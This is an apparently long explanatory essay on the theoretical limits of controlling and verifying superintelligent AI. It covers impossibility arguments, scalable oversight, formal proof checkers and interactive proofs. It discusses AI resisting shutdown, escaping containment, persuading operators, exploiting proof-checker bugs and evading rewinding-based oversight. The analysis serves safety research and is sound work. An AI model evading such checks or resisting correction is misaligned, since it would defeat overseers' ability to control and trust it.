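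The same thing could happen with a pump controller whose test lasts one day. Suppose version 0 delivers 100 units of water a day, and its pumps last 1,000 days. Each new version delivers one more unit a day but runs the pumps harder, which shortens their life by another 100 days. The test accurately shows daily output rising from 100 to 101 to 102 units, but the city ends up worse off because the total delivered over the life of the pumps falls from 100,000 units to 90,900 to 81,600.

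Scrivens asks what conditions a gate must meet to allow endless improvement at limited risk. Let δₙ be the probability that the gate accepts the nth proposed change if that change is harmful, and let rₙ be the probability if it is safe. The sum of the δₙ must be finite, so that the chance of never accepting a harmful change stays above zero, and the sum of the rₙ must be infinite, or improvement will eventually stop. A gate with δₙ = 1/(100n²) and rₙ = 1/n would satisfy both conditions.

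It is hard to make acceptances of harmful changes fall that much faster than acceptances of safe ones when the two look alike. *Empirical Validation of the Classification–Verification Dichotomy for AI Safety Gates* (Scrivens, 2026) reports tests of eighteen classifiers as gates for a small self-improving neural controller. All eighteen failed to meet the conditions, including deep networks that classified all their training examples correctly. Because a finite experiment cannot measure an infinite sum, these results are evidence about particular classifiers and one controller and do not establish a limit on every possible test.

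People can also check each change. A researcher who was about to join OpenAI told Der Spiegel (2026) that humans still decide which part of the code an AI should improve. The magazine also reports that AI writes more than 80% of the code for Anthropic's AI systems, but that the company's developers have to check it line by line. Such checks can catch a faulty change before anyone installs it. They are less likely to catch a drift like the pump controller's, where every change passes its own test and the harm appears only over the life of the pumps.

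## Does superior intelligence make a system unpredictable or uncontrollable?

Developers who check an AI's changes line by line face another difficulty if the AI is more intelligent than they are. The halting problem arises for a simple program like HaltHarm as much as for a superintelligence, but another argument against control is based on this gap in intelligence.

People usually trace the argument to the science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge. *Vingean uncertainty*, an online article about the idea, quotes his memory of trying to write about a human with amplified intelligence. The editor John Campbell's rejection letter began: "Sorry—you can't write this story. Neither can anyone else." An author can't work out what a far cleverer character would do. In *Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) extended the point to real machines and wrote that science-fiction writers increasingly "felt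 an opaque wall across the future".

Arbital's *Vinge's Principle* states that in any domain too complicated for perfect play, a less intelligent agent cannot predict the exact moves of a more intelligent one. The condition excludes noughts and crosses, where people know the best moves and no machine can outplay them.

Yampolskiy (2019), in *Unpredictability of AI*, presents the argument as a proof by contradiction:

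1. Suppose a person can accurately predict the decisions of a superintelligence.
2. That person could then make the same decisions.
3. The person would therefore be as intelligent as the superintelligence.
4. But a superintelligence is by definition more intelligent than any person, so the supposition is false.

The proof applies only to people working without help. With a second computer, an engineer could run an exact copy of the waterworks controller on the same sensor readings and learn each decision before the real controller acted on it, without becoming any more intelligent. Similarly, a reader commented on Arbital that a person could in principle work through a chess program's calculations on paper. Doing so would take far too long to be useful. A fast copy would show what the controller was about to do, but it wouldn't show whether the decision was wise.

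Even if nobody can predict all of a superintelligence's decisions, some may be easy to predict. For example, it could open a valve at noon every day, exactly as instructed, and still outthink everyone on every other subject.

### Predicting the moves and predicting the result

In 1997 the chess computer Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, as *Chess and Informatics* records. Its programmers could not have predicted its moves unaided, because anyone who could do that could play as well as Deep Blue. But they knew it would try to win.

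*Vingean uncertainty* compares Deep Blue with an imaginary player called RandomBlue. Before each move, you estimate how likely Deep Blue is to choose each option. If there are 20 legal moves and you have no idea which it prefers, you might give each a 5% chance. RandomBlue then picks a move at random, using your probabilities. You are exactly as uncertain about RandomBlue's next move as about Deep Blue's, but you expect to lose to Deep Blue and have a much better chance against RandomBlue, because a surprising move from Deep Blue is probably based on something you missed, while one from RandomBlue is probably a blunder.

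Being able to predict that Deep Blue will win does little to help its opponent. Similarly, if a superintelligence had a harmful goal, we might be able to predict only that it would succeed. But if the software that runs a chess game rejects illegal moves, we can also predict that a chess program will not make one, however well it plays and whatever its goal.

The same distinction applies to safety. Suppose the waterworks controller rolls dice to choose a chlorine dose between 1 and 3 milligrams per litre. We can't predict the exact dose, but we know it will never exceed 4. If safety means staying within a limit, a system can be safe even when none of its individual decisions can be predicted. Yampolskiy's conclusion that unpredictability "will forever make 100% safe AI an impossibility" does not follow under that definition.

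However, the world, unlike chess, has no short list of known rules. Yampolskiy cites Arbital's idea of "strong cognitive uncontainability", where a system uses facts we don't know in strategies we would not recognise in advance as successful. People from the tenth century could not have contained people from the twentieth, although both were equally human. Human psychology may hold similar surprises, since people keep discovering unexpected ways to influence one another. But we know enough chemistry to be confident that no intelligence could turn lead into gold with ordinary reagents.

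How well we can predict whether a constraint will hold therefore depends on how well we understand what enforces it. We understand water tanks well enough to rely on a limit on the flow. It would be much harder to guarantee that the controller could never persuade an operator to remove the shield.

Some of Vinge's critics made predictions about superintelligence anyway. Yampolskiy quotes the physicist Michael Nielsen, who argued that the laws of physics let us rule out some possibilities, and Bostrom, who suggested predicting the long-term future from the values of whoever builds the first superintelligence. In Bostrom's approach, great ability makes prediction easier because a more capable system is more likely to achieve its goals, but we need to know what those goals are.

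### A sequence that defeats any predictor

Rigorous results about the limits of prediction concern programs, not intelligence. In *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?*, Legg considers a predictor that reads a sequence of 0s and 1s and always produces a guess for the next digit. For any such program p, another program can generate a sequence by running p at each step and outputting the digit p did not guess, so every guess is wrong. For example, if p first guesses 0, the sequence starts with 1, and if p then guesses 1, the next digit is 0.

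This works the same way as the program that defeats a fast checker by consulting it. Random guessing doesn't help p much, because the second program can estimate the probability of each guess and output the digit that p is less likely to guess, so p does no better than a coin toss.

Legg also proves that powerful predictors must be complex. As before, K is the length of the shortest program that produces something.

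1. The program that defeats p consists of p and a short routine that reverses its guesses. So the complexity of the sequence it produces is at most K(p) + c, where c is a constant.
2. Suppose p can learn to predict every sequence with complexity up to n, meaning that it eventually stops making mistakes on each of them.
3. The sequence that defeats p must then have complexity above n.
4. Therefore K(p) + c is greater than n, so K(p) is greater than n − c.

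The theorem allows a simple predictor to succeed on some complex sequences. For example, a program that always guesses 0 is far simpler than a sequence of a million random digits followed by endless zeros, but it correctly predicts every digit after the first million.

The limit also doesn't rule out predicting one particular system. A short addition turns any program that generates a sequence into a predictor of that sequence. Engineers who have the controller's code and inputs therefore have a predictor, if they have enough computing power to run it. The limit matters more to people who have to learn to predict the controller from its behaviour alone.

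A sequence of doses can also be safe even if a predictor gets every one wrong. Suppose the controller adds 2 milligrams of chlorine per litre whenever the predictor p predicts 1, and 1 milligram whenever p predicts 2. Then p is wrong every day, but the dose never exceeds 2 milligrams per litre.

An agent also faces limits in judging its own forecasts. *Dual Computational Horizons* (Ganguly, 2025) combines Gödel's incompleteness results with the growth of small errors in chaotic systems to argue that no algorithmic agent can verify in every case how far ahead it can predict. This leaves open whether an agent could establish a shorter horizon that is safe to rely on in a particular case.

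### Computational irreducibility

Even if we have a system's full code, we might have to run every step to find out what it will do. The physicist Stephen Wolfram called this computational irreducibility. His main examples are cellular automata, such as a row of cells that each hold 0 or 1. At every step, each cell's new value depends on its old value and those of its two neighbours. There are 256 rules of this kind, and some produce patterns that look random.

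Yampolskiy mentions irreducibility alongside Rice's theorem as an established limit, but irreducibility is less settled. *Unpredictability and Computational Irreducibility* (2011) attributes to Wolfram the conjecture that most such systems have no shortcut, and finds the usual definition appealing but not robust. *Computational Irreducibility and Computational Analogy* (2013) tries to make the idea precise. Roughly, a function f is irreducible if no program can compute f(n) without following nearly the same path as computing f(1), f(2) and so on up to f(n). *Computational Irreducibility as the Foundation of Agency* (2025) bases a theory of autonomous behaviour on irreducibility, but acknowledges that it is hard to prove any physical system irreducible.

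An irreducible system may still be predictable in less detail. In *On computational irreducibility and the predictability of complex physical systems*, Israeli and Goldenfeld grouped neighbouring cells into blocks and kept only a summary of each block. For 240 of the 256 rules, they found a summary that follows a rule of its own. For example, rule 146 produces patterns that look random, but if we divide the row into blocks of three and record only whether all three cells are 1, the record follows rule 128, which soon settles down. They found no such summary for the other 16 rules, and did not know whether a longer search would find one.

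Rule 110 is especially relevant to control because it can carry out any computation. No program can decide everything about the automaton's future, but Israeli and Goldenfeld point out that it never generates the pattern 01010, which can appear only in the starting row. Five neighbouring cells depend on seven cells in the previous row, so anyone can confirm this by checking 128 cases. The result holds at every later step, whatever program the automaton is running. This constraint is useless, but it proves that a universal computer can obey an easily verified constraint.

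In physics too, a less detailed prediction is often enough. *Prediction* (2010) gives the example of an office containing about 10²⁵ air molecules. Each molecule becomes unpredictable after a few collisions, but we can still predict the room's temperature. The example may apply less well to a superintelligence, because air molecules do not cooperate to reach a goal. A capable planner could look for a single small action, such as a well-chosen message to an operator, that has a large effect.

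It may be especially hard to predict what such a planner could achieve. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), in *From AGI to ASI*, ask whether a superintelligence's capabilities are fundamentally unpredictable and answer "Not quite". They warn that theoretical limits may be a poor guide to those capabilities, since a superintelligence could not search every possible game of chess but could still play extremely well. For many problems, we may be able to learn how good an approximate solution can be only by finding one and running it. They recommend extrapolating from measured performance, a method that has worked remarkably well in some settings and failed in others. A shield's designers also need to predict capabilities, because they need to know which actions the system could take to get around it.

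### When the system learns the forecast

A forecast can become false because someone announces it. *Uncomputability and free will* (2012) argues that no algorithm can predict the behavior of every agent, since an agent could consult the algorithm about itself and do the opposite of what it predicts.

Suppose engineers show the waterworks controller a forecast of which of two valves, A or B, it will open. The controller might always open A, always open B, open the forecast valve, or open the other one. The displayed forecast can be correct in the first three cases but not in the fourth.

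Engineers can still make some correct forecasts about a contrary controller. If it responds to a forecast dose of x milligrams per litre by choosing 4 − x, a forecast of 2 will be correct. For the valves, the engineers could announce that the controller will open either A or B, which remains true however it responds.

The engineers could also keep the forecast to themselves. *The Ghost in the Quantum Turing Machine* (2013) points out that arguments of this kind do not rule out Alice predicting Bob, as long as she doesn't tell him her prediction. Secrecy might not last, because a superintelligence could work out how the engineers make their forecasts and run the same calculation. A physical limit on the valves is more reliable because it still works when the controller knows about it.

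### Four kinds of control

Yampolskiy (2020), in *On Controllability of Artificial Intelligence*, makes a wider case that nobody can have both complete control and complete safety. A journal published a later version as *On the Controllability of Artificial Intelligence* (2022). He illustrates four kinds of control with the self-driving car, whose passenger has asked it to stop:

- Under explicit control, the car stops at once, even in the middle of a motorway.
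- Under implicit control, it stops at the first safe place.
- Under aligned control, it guesses that the passenger needs a toilet and drives to a rest stop.
- Under delegated control, it waits for no order and takes the passenger to the gym, because it has decided that exercise would help.

Yampolskiy uses a paradox to argue against explicit control. Someone orders the machine, "Disobey!" If it obeys, it has disobeyed, and if it disobeys, it has done what the order required. Either way, he argues, the machine is not under control. He compares the order to Gödel's unprovable sentence, but that sentence is not contradictory. The order is closer to the liar paradox, "This sentence is false", because no response can satisfy it.

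A human employee couldn't obey the order "Disobey!" either, and nobody concludes from this that employers have no control over their staff. A waterworks controller could be built to accept only orders for specific physical actions, such as closing a valve. It would then reject "Disobey!", but the operators would lose nothing they needed.

A malicious order is a more serious problem. If an operator demands a poisonous dose, the controller must either poison the water or disobey. A machine therefore can't be both completely obedient and completely safe if someone can order it to cause harm, as Yampolskiy also argues. But this is true of much simpler machines too. A shower with a temperature limiter won't scald people however far they turn the handle, and most people prefer it to one that gives them complete control.

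In discussing delegated control, Yampolskiy mainly criticizes Yudkowsky's proposal that an AI act on what people would want if they knew more and thought faster. He objects that such an AI would serve an imagined future humanity whose values might be unacceptable to people today. He also argues that an ideal adviser must have different values from ours, since otherwise its advice would not be very useful. That is mistaken, because a doctor who shares a patient's wish to get well can still give useful advice by knowing more. His worry about changed values is harder to dismiss, and it applies to any system that acts on its own theory of what people ought to want.

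He treats implicit and aligned control as compromises that guarantee neither control nor safety. But the failure of both extremes doesn't show that everything between them fails, and he accepts that some balance might give a very beneficial system with limited risk. Designers can also combine kinds of control, so that a machine obeys "stop the pumps" literally but uses judgement about how to keep the city supplied.

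### Haider's five constraints

Haider's *The Impossibility of AI Containment* defines complete control as the ability to predict all of an AI's actions and ensure that it meets safety requirements in every situation. The controller that rolls dice doesn't meet this definition because its actions can't all be predicted, even though its doses are safe. Haider gives five reasons why complete control is impossible.

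The first argument, incompleteness, relies on the order to disobey. The second, indeterminacy, is that no fixed code can settle every moral question, such as whether a self-driving car should endanger its passengers to save pedestrians. This is a good reason to doubt that anyone can specify "harm" completely, but a limit on chlorine doesn't require a complete theory of ethics.

Incorrigibility means that a system may resist correction or shutdown because being switched off would prevent it from reaching its goal. One proposed remedy is to make the system indifferent to shutdown, but Haider explains that an indifferent system would not accept even a small loss to preserve its off switch. The waterworks controller, for example, might build a successor without one if doing so saved a little electricity. Engineers could avoid this particular failure by keeping the switch outside the system's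 reach. Genewein and colleagues are more optimistic and say that resistance to shutdown has known theoretical solutions, but they accept that nobody has yet turned these into practical guarantees for the most advanced systems.

The last two constraints, unverifiability and incomputability, rest on Löb's theorem and the containment proof by Alfonseca and colleagues. Neither result prevents an external limit from working on a particular machine. Haider recommends monitoring, human oversight and imperfect verification instead of complete control, which is consistent with this narrower reading of the two results.

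### Who has to prove what?

Yampolskiy argues that anyone who says the control problem is solvable must prove it, and that nobody has. This is a reasonable rule for deciding whether to build a superintelligence, because people who want to build something that could be catastrophic for everyone else should have to show that it is safe.

But he also concludes that no design for a controlled superintelligence exists. The lack of a proof that control is possible cannot establish a claim about every possible design. He quotes several people who make this point. Yudkowsky notes that a single counterexample would refute such a claim. The AI researcher Paul Christiano argues that early failures to solve a problem are weak evidence that it is impossible. The computer scientist Richard Lipton warns that impossibility proofs often rule out only one class of methods, and advises looking carefully outside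 that class.

Yampolskiy also collects impossibility results from many fields and argues that solving the control problem would contradict them. There would be a contradiction only if control required the tasks that those results rule out. The water tank's shield, for example, does not require them.

He also argues that AI control reduces to "the human control problem", so we can compare it with how societies control people and institutions. Patients can't predict a surgeon's every decision, and voters can't predict what a government will do in a crisis. Societies deal with this by limiting what any one person can do alone. For example, banks require two signatures for large payments, and courts can overturn a minister's decision. These arrangements sometimes fail, but they let people restrain others without predicting everything they will do.

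The comparison is less reassuring when applied to a superintelligence, because human institutions rely on people having roughly similar abilities. Vinge asks us to imagine being locked in a house by captors who think a million times more slowly than we do. One week for them would be about 19,000 years for us, and he has little doubt that we would find a way out. Extra thinking time would not help if there were no way out, but a useful system has to communicate with people, who might make mistakes.

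Vinge also argues that any rules strict enough to be effective would make a machine less capable than its unrestricted rivals, so competition would favour the dangerous machines. A limit on water levels barely reduces the usefulness of a system that runs a waterworks, but strict limits on one that designs weapons or trades shares might make it much less useful to its owner. This is a prediction about what people will choose to build, and no theorem about intelligence proves or refutes it.

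## Can a weaker overseer check a stronger system?

If people cannot follow a superintelligence's reasoning, they could use another machine to check its decisions. But that machine might also be wrong, so they would want a third machine to check the second, and so on without end.

Yampolskiy (2016), in *Verifier Theory and Unverifiability*, argues that we can't be completely certain about mathematical proofs, software or AI, because every checker must itself be checked. Each extra checker makes an undetected error less likely but never impossible. The last checker is usually a single human, whose brain nobody can verify. A checker that certifies itself doesn't solve the problem, since a faulty one could wrongly report that it is correct.

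Extra checkers help more when they make different mistakes. If each of three checkers independently misses an error 10% of the time, all three miss it only 0.1% of the time. But if they all miss the same errors, the combined miss rate stays at 10%.

Yampolskiy concludes that superintelligence is "unverifiable and so potentially unsafe". But the regress applies equally to pocket calculators, so it doesn't show whether a superintelligence would be especially hard to check. He also accepts that more checking can provide "as much assurance as we are willing to pay for", and says his own argument is not guaranteed to be correct, "but probably is".

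### A tower of supervisors

Gumbau Mezquita formalizes the regress as a theorem about a tower of AI systems. M₀ is the system people want to control, M₁ supervises M₀, M₂ supervises M₁, and so on. The theorem assumes that every supervisor can run any program and rewrites itself with an update rule that turns some safe programs into unsafe ones.

1. By his theorem about updates, no general method can tell in advance whether M₁ will still be a reliable supervisor after its next rewrite.
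2. M₂ could supervise M₁, but M₂ also rewrites itself, so the same limit applies to M₂.
3. A finite tower always has a top supervisor that nothing supervises, and every certificate about M₀ depends on it. An infinite tower has no level at which the problem disappears.

Gumbau Mezquita argues that a simple, fixed supervisor would not solve this problem because it would be too weak. If it observes a system's behaviour on only a limited set of inputs, the system could rewrite itself to behave identically on all of those and dangerously on one other. He concludes that scalable oversight, the attempt to let weaker overseers supervise stronger AI, cannot succeed, because any overseer strong enough to catch violations could not itself be certified.

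Neither half of this dilemma holds in general. The argument against weak supervisors assumes that they judge a system by watching it, but a supervisor that reads the code can check infinitely many inputs at once. For example, if the last instruction before the pump replaces any dose above 4 milligrams per litre with 4, a short proof shows that no input can make the system send the pump a higher dose.

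The argument against strong supervisors assumes that they rewrite themselves, but a supervisor that can run any program doesn't have to change itself. A laptop with fixed software is an example. People would still have to establish that the software is correct, but only once, so they would not need the tower of supervisors that the theorem describes.

### Small checkers for enormous proofs

It is much easier to check an answer than to find one. Finding two whole numbers above 1 whose product is 2,021 takes some searching, but anyone can confirm that 43 × 47 works. Formal proofs have the same advantage. *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) defines a formal proof as one that has been checked exhaustively down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. The checker compares each step with a fixed list of rules, so it doesn't need the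 author's reasons for choosing that step or the author's level of intelligence.

Suppose the superintelligence writes new software for a pumping station, along with a proof that the software never lets chlorine exceed the limit. Producing such a proof for a realistic system takes a lot of work, but the superintelligence does that work, and the overseer only has to run a proof checker. A correct checker rejects an invalid proof, whatever the superintelligence's motives.

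The checker can also be very small. *A Survey on Theorem Provers in Formal Methods* (2019) describes the de Bruijn criterion, the principle that a small checker should guarantee the correctness of all the mathematics in a system. The core of the proof assistant HOL Light has only about 400 lines of code, according to *Developments in Formal Proofs* (2014). By contrast, Anthropic's formal proof of Fermat's last theorem has 13 million lines of Lean code (Ilunga, *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin*, 2026).

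Researchers have used HOL Light to verify its own core. Because of Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, they first had to add a stronger axiom about very large infinite sets. They then rechecked the result with other proof assistants.

Lean now includes a proof checker that Claude wrote and proved consistent under close human supervision. Lean's official checker confirmed the consistency proof, which assumes that set theory is consistent (de Moura, 2026, *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*). The new checker can process Lean's whole mathematical library in about 100 seconds. So an AI can build part of its own oversight without people having to trust the AI, as long as they trust the official checker, the set theory, and the software and hardware that run both checkers.

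### False proofs that passed

These checkers are good but not perfect. In July 2026 someone published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, a famous open problem about a simple rule for changing whole numbers. *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (De Moura, 2026) reports that Lean's official checker accepted it because of a bug. An independent checker also accepted it because of an unrelated bug, which its developers had fixed a week before anyone reported the bug in the official checker. Lean's developers released a fix for the official checker within an hour of the report.

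Bugs in two separately written proof checkers would rarely affect the same proof by chance. But a system that searches for false proofs needs to find only one that exploits both bugs. Adding checkers still makes the search harder, though it helps less than it would if errors occurred at random. Engineers should assume that a superintelligence will search thoroughly.

Bugs outside the core can also mislead people. Ilunga describes a fault in how Lean handled text, rather than in the core's logic, that made it show check marks beside a bogus, very short proof of Fermat's last theorem. *Metamath Zero* (2019) reduces this risk by running its checker as a separate program, so that mistakes elsewhere can't corrupt it. People must still trust the part that displays the theorem.

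A correct checker can also accept a correct proof of the wrong statement. *The Limits of Machine-Certified Mathematics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (Karazoupis, 2026) gives a deliberately misleading version of Goldbach's conjecture, written with subtraction that stops at zero, so that 6 − 20 counts as 0. The primes 3 and 3 then satisfy the statement for every even number from 6 upwards. Six checkers accepted the proof, but of 999,998 even numbers tested, only the number 6 is the sum of 3 and 3.

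*Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) argues that translating mathematical prose faithfully into formal language is harder than the halting problem, because the prose can be ambiguous. It also argues that OpenAI's Lean proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, does not correspond to the written proof. Such a mismatch would not make the formal theorem false. A waterworks needs a faithful statement of what is safe, but the formal proof doesn't have to follow the same steps as a written explanation.

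Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) takes a similar middle position. A successful check is important evidence, but if an AI wrote the code, people need to run more tests before they rely on it.

### Testing a claim by asking questions

An overseer can sometimes test a claim without a full proof. In an interactive proof, a powerful system called the prover answers questions from a weaker one called the verifier. The verifier chooses some questions at random, so a dishonest prover can't prepare for them.

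Suppose the superintelligence claims that two jars of water are chemically different, but an operator can't tell them apart. The operator secretly tosses a coin to choose a jar, pours a sample from it, and asks the system which jar the sample came from. If the jars hold identical water, the system can only guess, so its chance of being right 20 times in a row is about one in a million. More intelligence wouldn't help it, as long as it can't find out how the coin landed.

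This method works for a wide range of questions. The theorem IP = PSPACE shows that every question in PSPACE has an interactive proof with a verifier that runs in polynomial time. However powerful the prover is, it has only a small chance of getting a false claim accepted. For example, a verifier could become confident that a program confined to m bits of memory never opens the safe, without running it for 2ᵐ steps. But with known methods the prover might need about that many steps itself, so even a superintelligence could not do this for every program with 300 bits of memory.

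An interactive proof of fixed length cannot settle an undecidable question. If it could, a computer could settle the question alone by working through every possible set of answers and calculating the best chance any prover has of convincing the verifier. Some true claims about safety have no proof in a given theory, and an overseer who relies on that theory cannot confirm them by asking more questions.

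The classical theorems also apply only to precisely defined computations. *How to Avoid Debate* (Chen, Kalai and Xi, 2026) gives the example of an AI that writes a long legal contract, where only a human can judge whether each passage is right. If the final verdict could depend on any single judgement, an overseer would have to check them all, and in general no interactive proof can avoid this.

Chen and colleagues study robust verdicts, which stay the same even if a small share of the human judgements are wrong. The AI records how it claims a person would judge each passage, and proves that its verdict follows from this record. Suppose the verdict can be wrong only if more than 5% of the recorded judgements are false. If it is wrong, a person who checks 60 judgements at random has about a 95% chance of finding a false one.

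The AI must not be able to change its record once it learns which judgements the person will check. *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* (Guan, Kalai and colleagues, 2026) prevents this by saving the AI's state and restoring it before each question, so that no answer can depend on the other questions. In the paper's experiment, a simple program that classifies handwritten digits stood in for the human judge. The overseer needed about 76 judgements to check computations that used up to 67 million.

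The guarantee holds even against a prover with unlimited computing power, but fails if the prover can store information somewhere that the overseer doesn't rewind. That is hard to rule out for a superintelligence connected to the outside world. A robust verdict is also unsuitable when a single bad judgement matters, such as when one clause in a contract gives away the waterworks.

Another method, debate, has two AI systems argue for opposing answers before a weaker judge. In theory, it can handle human judgements without assuming robustness. But Chen and colleagues point out that it relies on the two systems being equally able and on one of them being truthful. A dishonest debater can also construct an argument whose flaw is very hard to find.

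People can also make mistakes during a check. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) bases its guarantees on how often a check passes a false claim and how often the person carries out the check incorrectly. If the operator with the jars makes a mistake in 1% of rounds, and every mistake favours the system, the chance of accepting a false claim after 20 rounds rises only from 0.95 in a million to about 1.2 in a million. This calculation assumes the mistakes are independent, but a persuasive system might lead the operator into the same mistake every time.

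### A program the system cannot judge

Could a superintelligence at least be the final checker, if people had good reason to trust it? Panigrahy and Sharan (2025), in *Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-level Reasoning*, prove that such a system would have to miss something that people can prove. Their theorem depends on three definitions:

- A system is accurate if it never gives a false answer. It may abstain by answering "don't know".
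- A group of people trust a system if they assume that it is accurate.
- A system is human-level if it has some chance of solving every problem for which a person has a provably correct solution.

One proof shows that no system can be accurate, trusted and human-level at the same time. In the simplest version, a system A always finishes and judges whether a given program halts on every input. A program G contains A and runs it on G's own text. If A outputs "halts", G loops forever. Otherwise, G stops at once.

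1. If A outputs "halts", G loops forever, so A is wrong. An accurate A never gives this answer.
2. A must therefore output "does not halt" or "don't know", and in both cases G stops at once.
3. Since G stops, "does not halt" would also be false. An accurate A has to answer "don't know".
4. People who trust A assume that it is accurate, so they can follow these steps and prove that G halts.

The program G closely resembles Pérez-Acle's q, which opens the safe only if a checker certifies it. Panigrahy and Sharan add a comparison between what the system can answer and what people who trust it can prove.

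The full proof also covers systems that use random numbers or may never finish. In that version, G receives a program P and a text T, and checks whether T is a valid record of A judging P, instead of running A itself. If T is valid and ends with A's verdict that P halts, G runs P on the input (P, T) and puts the word "Not" in front of the output. Otherwise it stops. If A is accurate, G always halts, because it runs only programs that A has correctly judged to halt.

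Suppose some record T shows A judging that G itself halts. Given its own text and T, G would have to output "Not" followed by its own output. No finite text can equal itself with "Not" in front, so G would never finish, and A's verdict would be false. An accurate A therefore has no chance of giving that verdict.

The theorem also covers harm, as long as A always finishes and causes no harm while it runs. The program that A cannot judge is then essentially q.

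### Does calibration avoid the problem?

Panigrahy and Sharan extend the result to systems that may be wrong. They call a system calibrated if, whenever it outputs "halts" with probability p above zero, the program halts with a probability within 0.25 of p. The same rule applies to the output "does not halt".

One can build a program that runs the system on the program's own text many times to estimate whether p is above or below 0.5. The program loops forever if the estimate is above 0.5 and stops if it is below. The estimate is wrong at most 1% of the time.

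If p is above 0.5, the program halts at most 1% of the time. If p is below 0.5 but above zero, it halts at least 99% of the time. If p is exactly 0.5, the estimate rarely settles, and the program halts at most 10% of the time. The system is off by more than 0.25 in all three cases, so a calibrated system can never output "halts". The program then halts with at least 99% probability.

Panigrahy and Sharan conclude that the system must always abstain on this program, but their definition would also allow it to output "does not halt" about a quarter of the time. Either way, the system fails to give the right answer.

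This is stricter than the calibration people usually want from a forecaster. A weather forecaster is calibrated if it rains on about 70% of the days with a 70% forecast, even though each day is either wet or dry. Here the system must be nearly right about every program, whereas under the usual definition one strange program would hardly affect its record.

### What people know that the system doesn't

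The theorem does not show that people can reason better than the system. People who prove that G halts assume that A is accurate, and A cannot use that assumption in the same way. If A assumed its own accuracy, worked through the proof and output "halts", G would loop forever and A would be wrong. Löb's theorem creates a similar obstacle when a system has to trust its successor.

Another machine could make the same assumption and certify G. People also have blind spots of this kind. Suppose a program loops forever if an engineer called Alice certifies that it halts, and halts if she doesn't. If Alice is never wrong, she can't certify that it halts, but a colleague who trusts her can. We wouldn't conclude that the colleague is more intelligent than Alice.

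A could also prove that if A is accurate, G halts. The human proof establishes only this conditional statement unless we assume that A is accurate. The definitions don't count the statement as an answer, because A may only output a verdict or abstain. If people are wrong to trust A, their conclusion about G may be wrong too.

The definition of human-level is also demanding because a system that outperformed everyone at medicine, engineering and mathematics would not qualify if it missed one contrived program. Panigrahy and Sharan acknowledge that their result concerns the worst case and that such a system could solve a vast number of other problems. They suggest that programs that call the system may become more common as AI becomes more general. That is plausible, but few of these programs would have a reason to do the opposite of the system's verdict.

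A new version of A that recognised G would have its own G, but a waterworks loses nothing by rejecting such programs, just as it loses nothing by rejecting q. The theorem also does not settle whether people have good reason to trust A, which matters far more for oversight than whether A can judge G.

### Must an overseer be as complex as the system?

A different argument against weak overseers comes from cybernetics, the study of control in machines and living things. In the 1950s the psychiatrist Ross Ashby formulated the law of requisite variety, according to which a regulator can absorb only as much variety in disturbances as it has in its own responses. In 1970 he and Roger Conant published the good regulator theorem, which they summarised as "every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system".

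Some writers infer that an overseer must be as complex as the AI it oversees. *The CASE Framework* (2026) cites both results when discussing the limits of human oversight. *From Runtime Records to Legal Findings* (2026) uses Ashby's law to argue that a single audit is not enough for AI agents that keep producing new behaviour. It more carefully describes this argument as an application of the law, not a proof.

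The simplest form of the law follows from counting. Suppose a regulator faces 12 possible disturbances and has 3 responses, and no response produces the same outcome for two different disturbances. Each outcome can then result from at most 3 disturbances, one per response, so the 12 disturbances must lead to at least 12 ÷ 3 = 4 different outcomes. The regulator would need at least 12 responses to produce the same outcome every time.

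The water tank's shield has only two responses, opening and closing the valve. It can still protect the tank from a learner with trillions of internal states, because the learner can affect the tank only through the valve. Any level from 0 to 10 litres is safe, so the shield doesn't have to keep the water at one exact level. It therefore matters how varied the disturbances that can push the tank out of its safe range are, not how complex their causes are.

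The good regulator theorem doesn't require a copy of the system either. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026), which applies these ideas to AI judges, explains that the model in Conant and Ashby's proof only has to separate situations that call for different responses. For the tank, it has to tell levels below 2 litres from levels above 8. Brcic and Yampolskiy add that the theorem is about optimal regulators, and that a regulator can be good enough without being optimal.

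The internal model principle, a related result in control engineering, does require the controller to contain a copy of the process that generates the disturbances. But *The Algorithmic Regulator* (2025) notes that the classical version covers only linear systems whose rules don't change over time, which excludes a learning superintelligence.

Ashby's law identifies some real limits. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) gives the example of a heating system that is too weak to keep a room warm in a blizzard. It also points out that a response can come too late. A person who takes ten minutes to review each order can't oversee pumps that need a new order every second. If a superintelligence can build factories and release organisms as well as open valves, its overseers need an effective response to each kind of harm.

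An overseer may also lack information. Telling an AI judge who an email is for can help more than making the judge as complex as the system that wrote the email.

### What is left for people to decide

A regulator also needs a goal set, the range of states that count as acceptable. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* emphasises that, in Ashby's theory, the goal set has to come from outside the regulator. People can provide it even if they can't judge a superintelligence's individual decisions.

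Having people judge each decision is a poor use of their time anyway. The waterworks controller makes 288 decisions a day. If one in 10,000 is harmful, an operator who reviews every decision will see a harmful one about every five weeks, and could easily miss it among thousands of routine ones.

If the operators instead choose the specification, they can spend months on a few lines of text, consult chemists and doctors, and let the public object. A longer proof doesn't give them more to read. Fermat's last theorem, for example, takes one sentence to state, although its formal proof takes 13 million lines. Having operators choose the specification would make the job of the single human at the end of Yampolskiy's chain much more manageable.

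People can also test a specification on cases they understand. The misleading version of Goldbach's conjecture fails when someone tries the number 20, because 3 + 3 is not 20. The operators could likewise check whether their specification would have forbidden the worst water treatment accidents in history. They should be especially careful if the superintelligence helped write the specification, since an error that favours the system could be hard to notice.

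A good rule still needs a way to take effect. According to *From Runtime Records to Legal Findings*, someone must make a legal condition measurable, a sensor or record must capture it, and a decision rule must connect it to an intervention. A limit on chlorine easily meets these requirements, but "respect the interests of people downstream" does not until someone decides what to measure.

No proof checker or interactive proof can find a goal that people forgot to write down. If the treated water damages the river, someone has to notice, decide that the river matters and change the specification. That is possible only if the damage is reversible and the superintelligence cannot block the change.

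## What can be formally proved about learning systems now?

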